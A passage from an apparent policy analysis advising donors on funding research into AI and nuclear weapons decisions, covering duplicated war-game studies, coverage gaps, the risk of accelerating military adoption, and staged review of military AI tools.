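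The federation warns against "dashboard theater", in which officials collect measurements that never lead to action. Donors who fund more testing run the same risk. Before they pay for a new benchmark, they could ask which official would see the result and what score would lead that official to delay a system.

### Repetition, and help for the armed forces

One fair criticism is that a sudden increase in funding would pay for the same study many times. AI Frontiers points out that the many existing projects on AI and nuclear war have received millions of dollars from the Pentagon, Anthropic, Carnegie, the MacArthur Foundation and others. It argues that grants should go instead to work on arms races, misperception and manoeuvring missiles that leave leaders only minutes to decide. In support, it cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI, none of which concerned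 nuclear decisions. Armed forces would probably keep such a project secret, so its absence from public requests is weak evidence. But the criticism is still a reason not to fund many more war games in which a language model controls the weapons.

A fast build-up would make this worse, because researchers on short grants tend to choose studies they can finish in time. The quickest kind of study is to rent a commercial model and run it through an invented crisis. If 10 of the 30 project grants in the example went to such studies, they would cost $2.25 million a year, about as much as private donors now spend on the whole field. Some repetition is worth paying for, such as the few hundred runs of a single scenario that League and Dawson suggested.

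Donors can see all the proposals in a funding round, which applicants cannot, so they could combine similar ones or set aside money for subjects that nobody has covered. The roundtable's participants sorted the possible nuclear uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to planning, communications and the direction of forces. Donors could use that list to spot gaps, for example if most applications concern advice to leaders and none concerns communications.

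More expertise could also help armed forces adopt AI faster without making them more careful. Some accelerator fellows are exploring how missile crews could use AI. The course might help them reject a bad tool, but it might also help them get a risky one approved sooner because they can answer reviewers' questions. Similarly, a warning system that passes a harder test is safer, but commanders may then trust it with more tasks.

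The usual reply to the fear of helping the armed forces is that they will adopt AI anyway. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 treats adoption as a race, and the Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026, more than 1,000 times the extra $10 million. Withholding research would hardly slow such a programme. But the reply does less to show that research restrains the armed forces, because a small field may have little influence in either direction.

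The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments try AI first in maintenance, logistics and similar jobs, and require a new review, new tests and fresh approval before moving a tool to more dangerous work. Donors could favour studies that help to write and check such limits over work that only improves a tool's performance. They could also insist that grant holders be free to publish results that count against a system. However, the Manifund applicant warns that publishing a detailed account of how crises go wrong could show a state how to exploit a weaker rival. The applicant plans to ask trusted experts for comments first and to withhold the most sensitive parts.
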